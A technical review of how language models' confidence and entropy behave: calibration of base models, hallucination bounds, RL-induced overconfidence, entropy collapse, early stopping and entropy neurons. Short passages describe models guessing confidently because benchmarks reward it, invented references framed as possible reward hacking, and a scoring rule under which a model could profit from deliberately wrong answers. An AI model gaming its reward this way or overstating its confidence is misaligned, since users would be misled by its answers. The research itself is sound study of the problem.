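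The researchers then had the models judge their own answers using P(True). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, although the examples improved its calibration more than its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, and it helped more with short answers than with code or worked mathematics.

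P(True) requires a proposed answer, but Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They added a small extra output to the network to predict the label, and trained it together with the rest of the network.

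The table shows the AUROC for the largest model, trained either on trivia alone or on the first four tasks together:

| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Some of the ability carried over to new tasks, but calibration often didn't. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low scores to nearly all the story completions. P(IK) did rise, as it should, when the prompt included a relevant source or a useful hint.

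A high P(IK) doesn't always mean the model knows the answer. If the question asks for any composite number from 1 to 100, for example, random guesses are right about three quarters of the time (Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to Owain Evans). P(IK) could also reflect how hard a question is for any model. But in a comparison of two similarly capable models with different training data, each was somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's, so at least part of the signal seems to be specific to the model.

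### Calibration over meanings

Most answers take several tokens and can be worded in many ways. Base models are also calibrated on such answers under certain conditions, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation.

To define calibration over meanings, a function B assigns each possible response to a class, much as semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. The model's semantic confidence is the total probability of its most likely class. The model is calibrated if this confidence matches how often that class is right, so when the confidence is 70%, the class should be right 70% of the time.

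The rescaling argument applies here with one change. Take all the questions on which the model has semantic confidence c. Multiply the probability of every string in the top class by exp(τ), where τ is a small number, and rescale so that the total is 1 again. At τ = 0, the slope of the average loss is

slope = c − accuracy

If the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, the slope is 0.1, so lowering the probability of the top class would reduce the loss, though by at most about 0.03 bits per question. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment reduces the loss. Their explanation assumes that training is thorough enough to find adjustments that reduce it when they are easy to learn.

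The adjustment is harder than it looks because the model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of openings such as "It's" and "The", which come before the city. So before it starts writing, it needs to predict how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is correct. The researchers prove that the adjustment is simple for a model that can make this prediction, but they don't prove that training will find the adjustment.

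The theory predicts calibration for base models that answer directly. It gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning, which doesn't minimise log loss, or when a model reasons step by step and can't predict its answer at the start.

They tested these predictions in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The questions came from two trivia sets and two mathematics sets, and they sampled 50 responses per question at a temperature of 1. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including those with under a billion parameters. Unlike in the multiple-choice tests, calibration didn't improve with size. Many post-trained models were overconfident.

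Base models were calibrated on mathematics problems when they had to answer immediately, but step-by-step reasoning unexpectedly made them underconfident on the same kinds of problems. Suppose that for every question, 60% of a model's samples give the right answer and the rest give various wrong ones. The model's confidence in its most common answer is 0.6, but that answer is always right.

The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's own answers from the question alone, using Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. Calibration error was lower for the models and response styles whose answer distributions were easier to predict. This is only a correlation, but it supports the explanation and suggests a practical check, since the test can be run without knowing the correct answers.

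Measuring semantic confidence takes many samples, which should be drawn at a temperature of 1 because a lower temperature would make them agree more often. The theory requires questions that resemble the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA. This doesn't conflict with the good calibration on TruthfulQA in 2022, because that result came from listing the answer options.

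### Entropy drift in long texts

A model's average entropy equals its average log loss on human text. The equality can fail when the model generates text, because each new distribution then depends on the model's own earlier tokens.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) calls a model entropy calibrated if the entropy of the text it generates equals its log loss on human text. The researchers had base models from four families, with up to 72 billion parameters, continue Wikipedia articles, stories and programs for up to 1,024 tokens. The entropy per token kept rising as the generated text went on, while the loss per token on human text stayed level or fell slightly. Braverman and colleagues had earlier found the same rise in entropy, along with a growing number of errors.

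The likely cause is that small mistakes accumulate. A model has to give some probability to a huge number of rare tokens, and over a long text it will eventually pick one that doesn't fit. The text then no longer resembles the training data, which makes the following distributions wider and further mistakes more likely.

Increasing model size improves calibration surprisingly little, especially for prose. Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which the calibration error is proportional to the number of parameters raised to an exponent of about −0.05 for the two kinds of prose and −0.3 for code. Making a model ten times larger would therefore cut the error by about 11% for prose and by half for code.

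A simplified model of rare tokens gives a possible reason. If the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of producing a token that appeared only once in training falls with the number of training tokens m as

m^(1/α − 1)

For prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For code, α is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to the measured value. The researchers acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish this relationship.

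The usual remedy is to remove the least likely tokens before sampling, or to lower the temperature. This makes long text more coherent but less varied. A model that can never produce a rare token also assigns no probability to human text that contains it, so its log loss rises. In the experiments, lowering the temperature reduced entropy but always raised the loss, and post-training did the same. Cao and colleagues prove that a model could avoid this trade-off by adjusting each token's probability according to how much entropy is likely to follow it. But their procedure is impractical because it would need a separate predictor for every position and every possible token.

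Because of the drift, a wide distribution near the end of a long response isn't directly comparable with one near the beginning. A threshold fitted to short answers could flag tokens just because they come late in the response.

### Why a calibrated model can state falsehoods

Suppose the training text doesn't include a little-known person's birthday, and a base model has to complete the sentence "Her birthday is". The distribution with the lowest expected loss gives about 1/365 to each date. This is perfectly calibrated, but the date the model generates will still be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The sentence will look as definite as one about Einstein's birthday, because the uncertainty is visible only in the probabilities.

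*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) used this observation to derive a lower bound on the rate of false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the bound to models that respond to prompts and can say "I don't know".

Their argument starts from a statistical estimate associated with Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear exactly once, about a fifth of further facts from the same source would be new. A calibrated model has to leave roughly that much probability for facts it hasn't seen. When the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, it can't tell which of the possible new statements are true. In this simplified setting, with a probability of at least 99%,

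error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. Training should make δ small, by a derivative argument like the one above.

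Facts that appear many times, such as the capitals of countries, have a low s, and models rarely get them wrong. Patterns such as spelling are also easy to learn. A more general version of the result covers other causes of error. It applies to a well-calibrated model when the possible false statements far outnumber the true ones. Suppose the model's probabilities are used to classify statements as true or false, in a test with equal numbers of true statements and random errors. The rate at which the model produces false statements is then at least roughly twice its error rate on that test.

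A finished product can still avoid false statements. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never makes a false statement, but it predicts text very poorly, and by their theorem it must be miscalibrated. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, likewise stresses that models can decline to answer.

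Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question whether calibration is the real cause of a model's falsehoods. Within the same mathematical framework, they prove that a model which assigns probability to statements outside its training data will very probably produce falsehoods, whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration would therefore help only if it stopped the model from saying anything new. The framework assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, because a model can work out a sum it hasn't seen.

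### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this, because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for declining to answer and one gave partial credit.

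They propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. With a 1-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a 3-point penalty, only if it is more than 75% likely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using 4,326 short factual questions and four leading models from late 2025. They compared having the model answer normally with having it answer twice and decline if the answers disagree.

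| Model | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: safeguard | Score with stated 1-point penalty: ordinary | Score with stated 1-point penalty: safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score once wrong answers lost a point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without it, which is worse than never answering. They were overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer.

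The main objection is that this doesn't show how much of the problem comes from grading. The experiment shows that the scoring rule changes which method looks better, but it doesn't show that past scoring rules made the models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that in the theory, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess are both causes, but the theory doesn't separate them empirically.

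Language models have been well known for inventing references, which is hard to explain with the argument about rare facts. Books and articles tend to appear many times in the training text, on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, so by that argument, models should make few errors about them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that neural networks may be worse than a database at storing titles. If so, better grading could teach a model to decline more often, but it wouldn't supply the missing reference.

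## How post-training narrows the distribution

Minimising log loss keeps a base model's probabilities close to the frequencies in text. Reinforcement learning instead maximises a score, and concentrating probability on fewer responses can often raise the average score, even if the model has learned nothing new about which answers are true.

### The reward-tilting formula

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, each response gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The reward can come from a second model that predicts which responses people prefer, or from a program that checks the answer. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the text fluent and varied. Training then maximises

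average reward − β × KL(p_new ‖ p_old)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. At the best trade-off, the quantity r(y) − β log(p_new(y) / p_old(y)) is the same for every response y, where r(y) is its reward. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one response to another would increase the total. Solving for the new probability gives

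p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula is the same for human preferences and checkable answers, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out, because only the source of the reward differs.

Suppose a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the first has a reward one point higher, and β is 0.5:

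| Answer | Old probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 1 | 7.39 | 4.43 | 0.92 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 |

The entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.41 bits. If the extra point was for a friendlier tone, this drop reflects no new information about the question. Suppose the first answer is right on 60% of such questions. Then the old probability of 60% was calibrated, and the new probability of 92% is 32 percentage points too high.

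*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update, with the old distribution as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, the example goes wrong because a reward for tone is not evidence about truth.

A smaller β makes the effect stronger. In the example, β = 1 would give the first answer a probability of 0.80, and β = 0.25 would give it 0.99. With no penalty, the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

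Tilting usually narrows a distribution because rewards mostly favour responses the model already tends to give. But it can also widen one. If the old probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the extra point of reward goes to the less likely answer, the new ones are 0.55 and 0.45.

### Why a reward for correct answers doesn't fix this

A reward for being right might seem to protect calibration, but it doesn't. Return to the questions on which the first answer is right 60% of the time and the second 40%, and suppose the model can't tell the two cases apart. If it gives the first answer with probability p, its average reward is

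0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the first correct 60% of the time and the second 40%, and a model gives the first with probability p. Log loss is lowest at p = 0.6, but the expected reward for correct answers is highest at p = 1. Moving from 0.6 to 1 raises the model's accuracy from 52% to 60%, because it stops sampling the less likely answer. The model's knowledge hasn't changed, but its confidence is now useless because it assigns 100% probability to an answer that is correct 60% of the time. A KL penalty with a large enough coefficient β would stop the shift partway, but some developers of reasoning models leave the penalty out.

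### GPT-4 before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the loss of calibration widely known. OpenAI took a subset of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and compared the probability GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A to D with how often that letter was right. The base model's points lay almost exactly on the diagonal of the reliability diagram, with an ECE of 0.007. After post-training, the ECE was 0.074.

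The model did equally well on average before and after post-training on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI tried, so lost knowledge does not explain the drop in calibration. Post-training also greatly improved the model's performance on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. OpenAI did not say which part of post-training reduced calibration, and the result covers only one model and one kind of question.

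### Models since GPT-4

*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* repeats the test on open-weight models from five providers, using four sets of multiple-choice questions. In most model families, post-training for instruction following worsened calibration. Many of these models put nearly all their probability on one answer letter, the extreme case that temperature scaling can't repair. Mistral's models were the main exception.

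Among reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their final probabilities collapsed. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 worked through several options at length, and their calibration was about as good as that of their base models, or better. The researchers suspect that the providers' training methods explain the difference, but they had no access to the training details.

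Other comparisons suggest that training on preferences is a particular problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and its ideal result is the same tilted distribution as in the formula above. DPO had the worst calibration of the methods compared in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025). In a family of Mistral models, Nakkiran and colleagues also found that the DPO version was miscalibrated, while the base model and a version trained only to imitate example answers were better calibrated. Their theory predicts something like this, since imitation still minimises log loss.

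The loss of calibration from post-training is partly reversible. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to correct a post-trained model's confidence, without labelled answers. A small base model, Gemma-3-12B, was enough to reduce GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) from 21.2% to 7.0%. For a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on examples and then with DPO, ECE on medical questions fell from 25.2% to 5.4%.

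### Entropy collapse

Developers train most reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of responses to the same problem and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If six of eight responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training raises the probability of every token in the responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of every token in those with negative advantages.

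During reinforcement learning, the average entropy of the model's tokens often falls steeply and stays low, which researchers call entropy collapse. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which reinforcing successful responses narrows the distribution, so the model tries fewer alternatives and finds fewer new ways to succeed. Training then reinforces an even smaller set of responses.

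Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that performance and entropy follow a simple curve in training runs where nobody intervenes to keep entropy up:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

In the formula R = b − a·e^H, R is the score on test problems, H is the average entropy, and a and b are numbers fitted to the run. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.7, the score rises from 16% to 37% as entropy falls from 1 to 0.5. The score can't exceed 50%, its value at zero entropy, because entropy can't fall any further.

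They also derived why entropy falls. It falls when a token's probability and its advantage are positively related, meaning that training mostly boosts tokens that were already likely. It rises when training boosts unlikely tokens, as in the example where 0.9 and 0.1 became 0.55 and 0.45. In their experiments, the relationship stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. According to verl's *Recipe*, a guide for an open-source training library, limiting the updates on the tokens with the strongest relationship raised average scores over plain GRPO by 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

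The curve describes what happens under ordinary training, but reasoning can also improve without a loss of entropy. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) show this in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. In one run, they added a bonus for entropy whenever it fell below its level before training. Accuracy on the AIME competition kept rising while entropy hovered around that level, and ended higher than in the run without the bonus, where entropy collapsed and accuracy soon levelled off.

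Jin and colleagues also compared the average logprobs of right and wrong responses. Before training, right responses had clearly higher values. GRPO raised both and narrowed the gap between them. A small entropy penalty made the overconfidence worse than it was under plain GRPO, a small bonus made it milder, and a larger bonus made it milder still. Because they varied the entropy setting deliberately, their results are better evidence that low entropy and overconfidence occur together than a comparison of finished models would be.

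Some ordinary training choices had a large effect on entropy:

- **The limit on each update.** GRPO normally stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20% in one round. A token at 0.01 can then only reach about 0.012, which protects the tokens that are already on top. Raising the limit to 28% prevented the collapse.
- **The variety of the problems.** Less varied training data led to lower entropy. A model trained on about 600 problems was roughly as accurate as one trained on all 17,000, so accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the difference.

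Entropy also fell further on prompts like those in the training data than on other prompts. A threshold fitted on one kind of question may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model.

### Tokens where the reasoning branches

An average over all tokens doesn't show how unevenly entropy is distributed. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens of Qwen3-8B's reasoning on AIME problems. More than half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672 nats (roughly 1 bit).

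The tokens with the highest entropy were mostly words that determine where the reasoning goes next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Wang and colleagues call these forking tokens. The tokens with the lowest entropy completed something already begun, such as a word, a line of code or a mathematical expression.

Researchers tested the role of the forking tokens by changing the temperature separately at those tokens and at the others. Lowering it at the forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it moderately at the forking tokens helped, while raising it at the others could turn the output into nonsense.

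They then trained models using only the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy and ignoring the rest. The table shows the change in score compared with training on all tokens:

| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +5.2 points | +4.8 points |
| Qwen3-32B | +7.7 points | +11.0 points |

When trained on only the fifth of tokens that are forks, the smaller Qwen3-8B did about as well as when trained on all tokens. Training on the other four fifths made results much worse. Most of the learning therefore seems to happen at the forks, at least for this model family and for mathematics.

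The training mostly did not change where the model was uncertain. When Wang and colleagues compared Qwen3-14B before and after training, 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same. But they trained with the higher update limit that prevents collapse, so a run that does collapse might preserve less of the pattern.

In a reasoning model's output, a wide distribution at "however" mostly reflects a choice between lines of argument. These may lead to the same answer, just as different wordings can express the same answer, so a wide distribution there doesn't necessarily indicate low confidence in the answer.

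### Using entropy to stop reasoning early

Some of the confidence signal survives post-training. Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, found that the entropy in a reasoning model's working was good enough for deciding when the model can stop.

One system lets a model reason in up to four steps of at most 8,192 tokens each. After the first step, it computes the mean entropy over the 20 most probable tokens at each position. If the mean is below a threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, the model continues. The threshold is the mean entropy of correct answers, estimated from as few as five to ten examples.

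The reported savings in computation were:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 36.7% | 26.7% | 40.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.7% | 40.0% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.3% | 40.0% | 50.5% |

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. In the main results, accuracy matched the accuracy with all four steps in every case, but in a separate comparison gpt-oss-20b lost 2 points on AIME 2024.

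The savings are probably somewhat overstated. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, and all six AIME figures are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests that they count problems stopped early rather than tokens saved. A problem that stops early still uses tokens on its first step.

On GPQA Diamond, the larger test, the mean entropies of right and wrong answers differed by a moderate 0.72 to 0.82 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70 if the values are normally distributed. The differences on AIME were mostly larger, up to 1.95 standard deviations, but they rest on very few errors, because a model that gets 86% of 30 problems right leaves only four wrong answers to compare.

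Llama 3.3 70B is an instruction-following model without this kind of reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, its mean entropy was 0.242 for right answers and 0.255 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Sharma and Chopra conclude that advanced post-training produces a usable entropy signal, which ordinary instruction-tuned models lack.

That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which is one model on one set of questions. Ordinary instruction-tuned models do show a signal elsewhere. In the tests of the Calibrated Entropy Score, mean entropy ranked Llama-3-8B's answers on GSM8K clearly better than chance. *HALT-CoT*, which stops reasoning when the entropy of the possible final answers is low, cut token use on GSM8K by 25% for GPT-4, also not a reasoning model, and kept its accuracy at 92%. The null result for Llama may be due more to very hard science questions than to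 the type of training.

### How both findings can be true

An overconfident model's probabilities can still help rank its answers, because calibration and ranking are separate properties. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen2.5-7B base model by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The average probability of the model's answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, the best of all the scores they tried on that model, but an ECE of 0.36. Since the model was wrong on 37% of the questions, an ECE that high means its probabilities must have been close to 1 almost everywhere, as usually happens once the reasoning before the answer has determined it. The small differences between those probabilities still separated correct answers from wrong ones fairly well.

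Early stopping needs only the ranking, because labelled examples set the threshold. This would explain why Sharma and Chopra's method works on models whose probabilities should not be taken literally. It also fits their finding that no threshold carried over from one model or benchmark to another.

The narrower gap that Jin and colleagues measured is harder to reconcile with this account, since they describe it as a loss of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But a smaller gap between the averages for right and wrong answers doesn't always mean worse ranking. If the values within each group also move closer together, the two groups can overlap as little as before.

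Where in a response one measures confidence also matters. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways on the same mathematics problems. One version imitated correct solutions from a stronger model, another was trained by reinforcement learning, and the third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies target probabilities for each token. They measured confidence with the same formula as Deep Think with Confidence, both at the very start of the response and over the whole response.

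| Training | AUROC for predicting solved problems, before any working | Accuracy of majority vote | Accuracy of vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before it started working, the reinforcement-learning model was more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Over a complete solution, filtering by confidence helped only this model out of the three trained models. Li and colleagues found that its confidence becomes informative only after it has committed to an approach. Leaving out the uninformative part of each solution raised its accuracy to 63.5%. The distilled model's confidence was useful early on but misleading later.

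These are averages over four benchmarks, two of which have only 30 problems each. Much of the gain from filtering came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. The comparison is still useful because the three versions have the same origin and differ in their training.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* describes a similar change within a single chain of reasoning. Entropy starts high while the model explores, then drops sharply, and answers after the drop are stable and much more accurate. Models often continue for many tokens after the drop, so stopping early can save those tokens with little loss of accuracy.

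Another possibility is that reasoning moves the useful signal from the token probabilities to the variation between samples. *The Cost of Reasoning* also compared the calibration of its image-question models with and without reasoning. Token probability was the best-calibrated score in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset without reasoning, while agreement between sampled answers was best in 13 of 16 with it. Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 comparisons but usually worsened that of token probabilities. On one set of visual mathematics problems, for example, the ECE of one model's token probabilities rose from 0.047 to 0.200.

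### Rewarding calibration directly

If a right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model end its response with an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, written out as text. The reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability.

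Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The expected reward is highest when q = p, and it is then

p − p(1 − p) = p²

An answer that is 60% likely to be right scores 0.36 on average if the model states a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 if it states a confidence of 1. When the stated confidence matches the probability p that the answer is right, the average score is p², so the model scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with a confidence of zero, scores zero.

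This last property depends on the scoring rule. With the log score in place of the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with scoring rules whose penalties are bounded, but the log score's penalties are unbounded.

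The training questions came from HotpotQA, with none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs removed, so some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. One model was trained with the new reward and another with the ordinary right-or-wrong reward. The last two columns are averages over six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

| Model and confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE elsewhere |
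|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated confidence | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer-token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward, stated confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

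The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It did slightly better than a separate classifier, which needs a second large model. On unfamiliar datasets, its ECE was 0.21, which is still poor but about half that of the ordinary reward. Training on mathematics similarly reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. The best-calibrated mathematics model was first trained to imitate 500 written analyses of uncertainty, but its accuracy on other subjects then dropped significantly.

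The reward applies to the confidence the model writes down and does not directly encourage a wider distribution over answer tokens. To benefit from this training, a user has to read the stated confidence rather than the token probabilities.

Other researchers dispute that the improvement comes with almost no loss of accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence from 0.88 to above 0.98 and made its calibration worse, and that existing ways of adding calibration to the reward noticeably reduced accuracy. Damani and colleagues' proof concerns the best possible model, and even if accuracy and calibration are compatible there, they can still push the network's parameters in different directions during training. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) summarises the proposed solution as training the reasoning tokens for accuracy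 and the confidence tokens for calibration, with separate advantages for each.

The training algorithm can also make a model miscalibrated, even when the reward is a good scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of random yes-or-no outcomes, including the results of biological experiments. PPO and RLOO produced well-calibrated models, but GRPO produced overconfident ones because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

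A calculation with the Brier score shows how GRPO can make predictions overconfident. Suppose an event occurs 70% of the time and a model's predictions are all close to 0.7. Raising a prediction by 0.01 gains about 0.006 when the event occurs and loses about 0.014 when it doesn't. Weighted by 70% and 30%, the gain and the loss cancel, so the prediction stays near 0.7. But the rewards within a group also vary more when the event doesn't occur, by the same ratio of 14 to 6. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of these rewards, which makes the two cases count equally. The prediction is then pushed up 70% of the time and down equally hard 30% of the time, so it climbs towards 1. When Bereket and Leskovec removed the division, GRPO's predictions were calibrated.

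## What inside the network sets and tracks the spread

Researchers have partly explained how the numbers inside a network widen or narrow its output distribution. They have also tested whether hidden states contain information about an answer's correctness that the output probabilities lack.

### From the last hidden state to the distribution

The hidden state at a token position is a running total to which each layer adds a vector. That vector comes partly from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and partly from neurons. A neuron computes one number, called its activation, from the text so far and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number.

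Three steps turn the final total into probabilities:

1. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry and divides by their standard deviation.
2. The output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, multiplies the result and gives one logit per token.
3. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Apart from some constants, the logits are

z = W × (x − mean(x)) / sd(x)

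where x is the last hidden state and W is the output matrix.

The direction of x matters because a token's logit depends on how closely the normalised vector lines up with that token's row. A vector that points along the row for "Canberra" gives a narrow distribution, while one halfway between the rows for "Canberra" and "Sydney" gives the two tokens nearly equal probabilities.

The vector's length affects the spread less directly. Normalisation gives every vector the same length, so doubling x doesn't change the logits. If the normalised vector could be longer, all the gaps between logits would widen, as they do at a lower temperature. The share of its length that lies in directions that affect the logits can still vary.

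Suppose the hidden state has a length of 3, all of it in directions that affect the logits, and gives the three cities their usual logits of 4, 2 and 1. A neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in a direction that affects no logit. The total length becomes √(3² + 4²) = 5, so normalisation shrinks the part that affects the logits to three fifths of its earlier size, and the logits become 2.4, 1.2 and 0.6. The probability of "Canberra" falls from 0.84 to 0.68 and the entropy rises from 0.76 to 1.20 bits, the same change that a temperature of 1.67 would produce.

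### Entropy neurons

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that some neurons in the last layer work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons, called entropy neurons, because they have unusually large output vectors but hardly change any token's logit relative to the others. Training penalises large weights, so vectors that large should have shrunk unless they were useful.

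GPT-2 Small's hidden states have 768 entries. Stolfo and colleagues split the model's output matrix into 768 independent directions and ranked them by how strongly they affect the logits. The effect drops to almost zero for about the last dozen directions, and the entropy neurons' vectors lie almost entirely within those. An active entropy neuron therefore lengthens the hidden state with little direct effect on the logits. Normalisation then divides by a larger number, which brings all the logits closer together.

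To test this, they ablated neurons one at a time, replacing each neuron's activation with its average, and measured the change in log loss. They then repeated the ablation with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference. For six entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the ablation's effect on the loss, and in some cases most of it.

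Most of the models examined had entropy neurons, including a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Normalisation accounted for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

One of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small acts as a hedge. It slightly raises the loss on tokens that the model predicts correctly and prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. In one passage, the model wrongly predicted that "otherapy" would follow "Mes", and the neuron's activity limited the loss. Log loss rewards this trade because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

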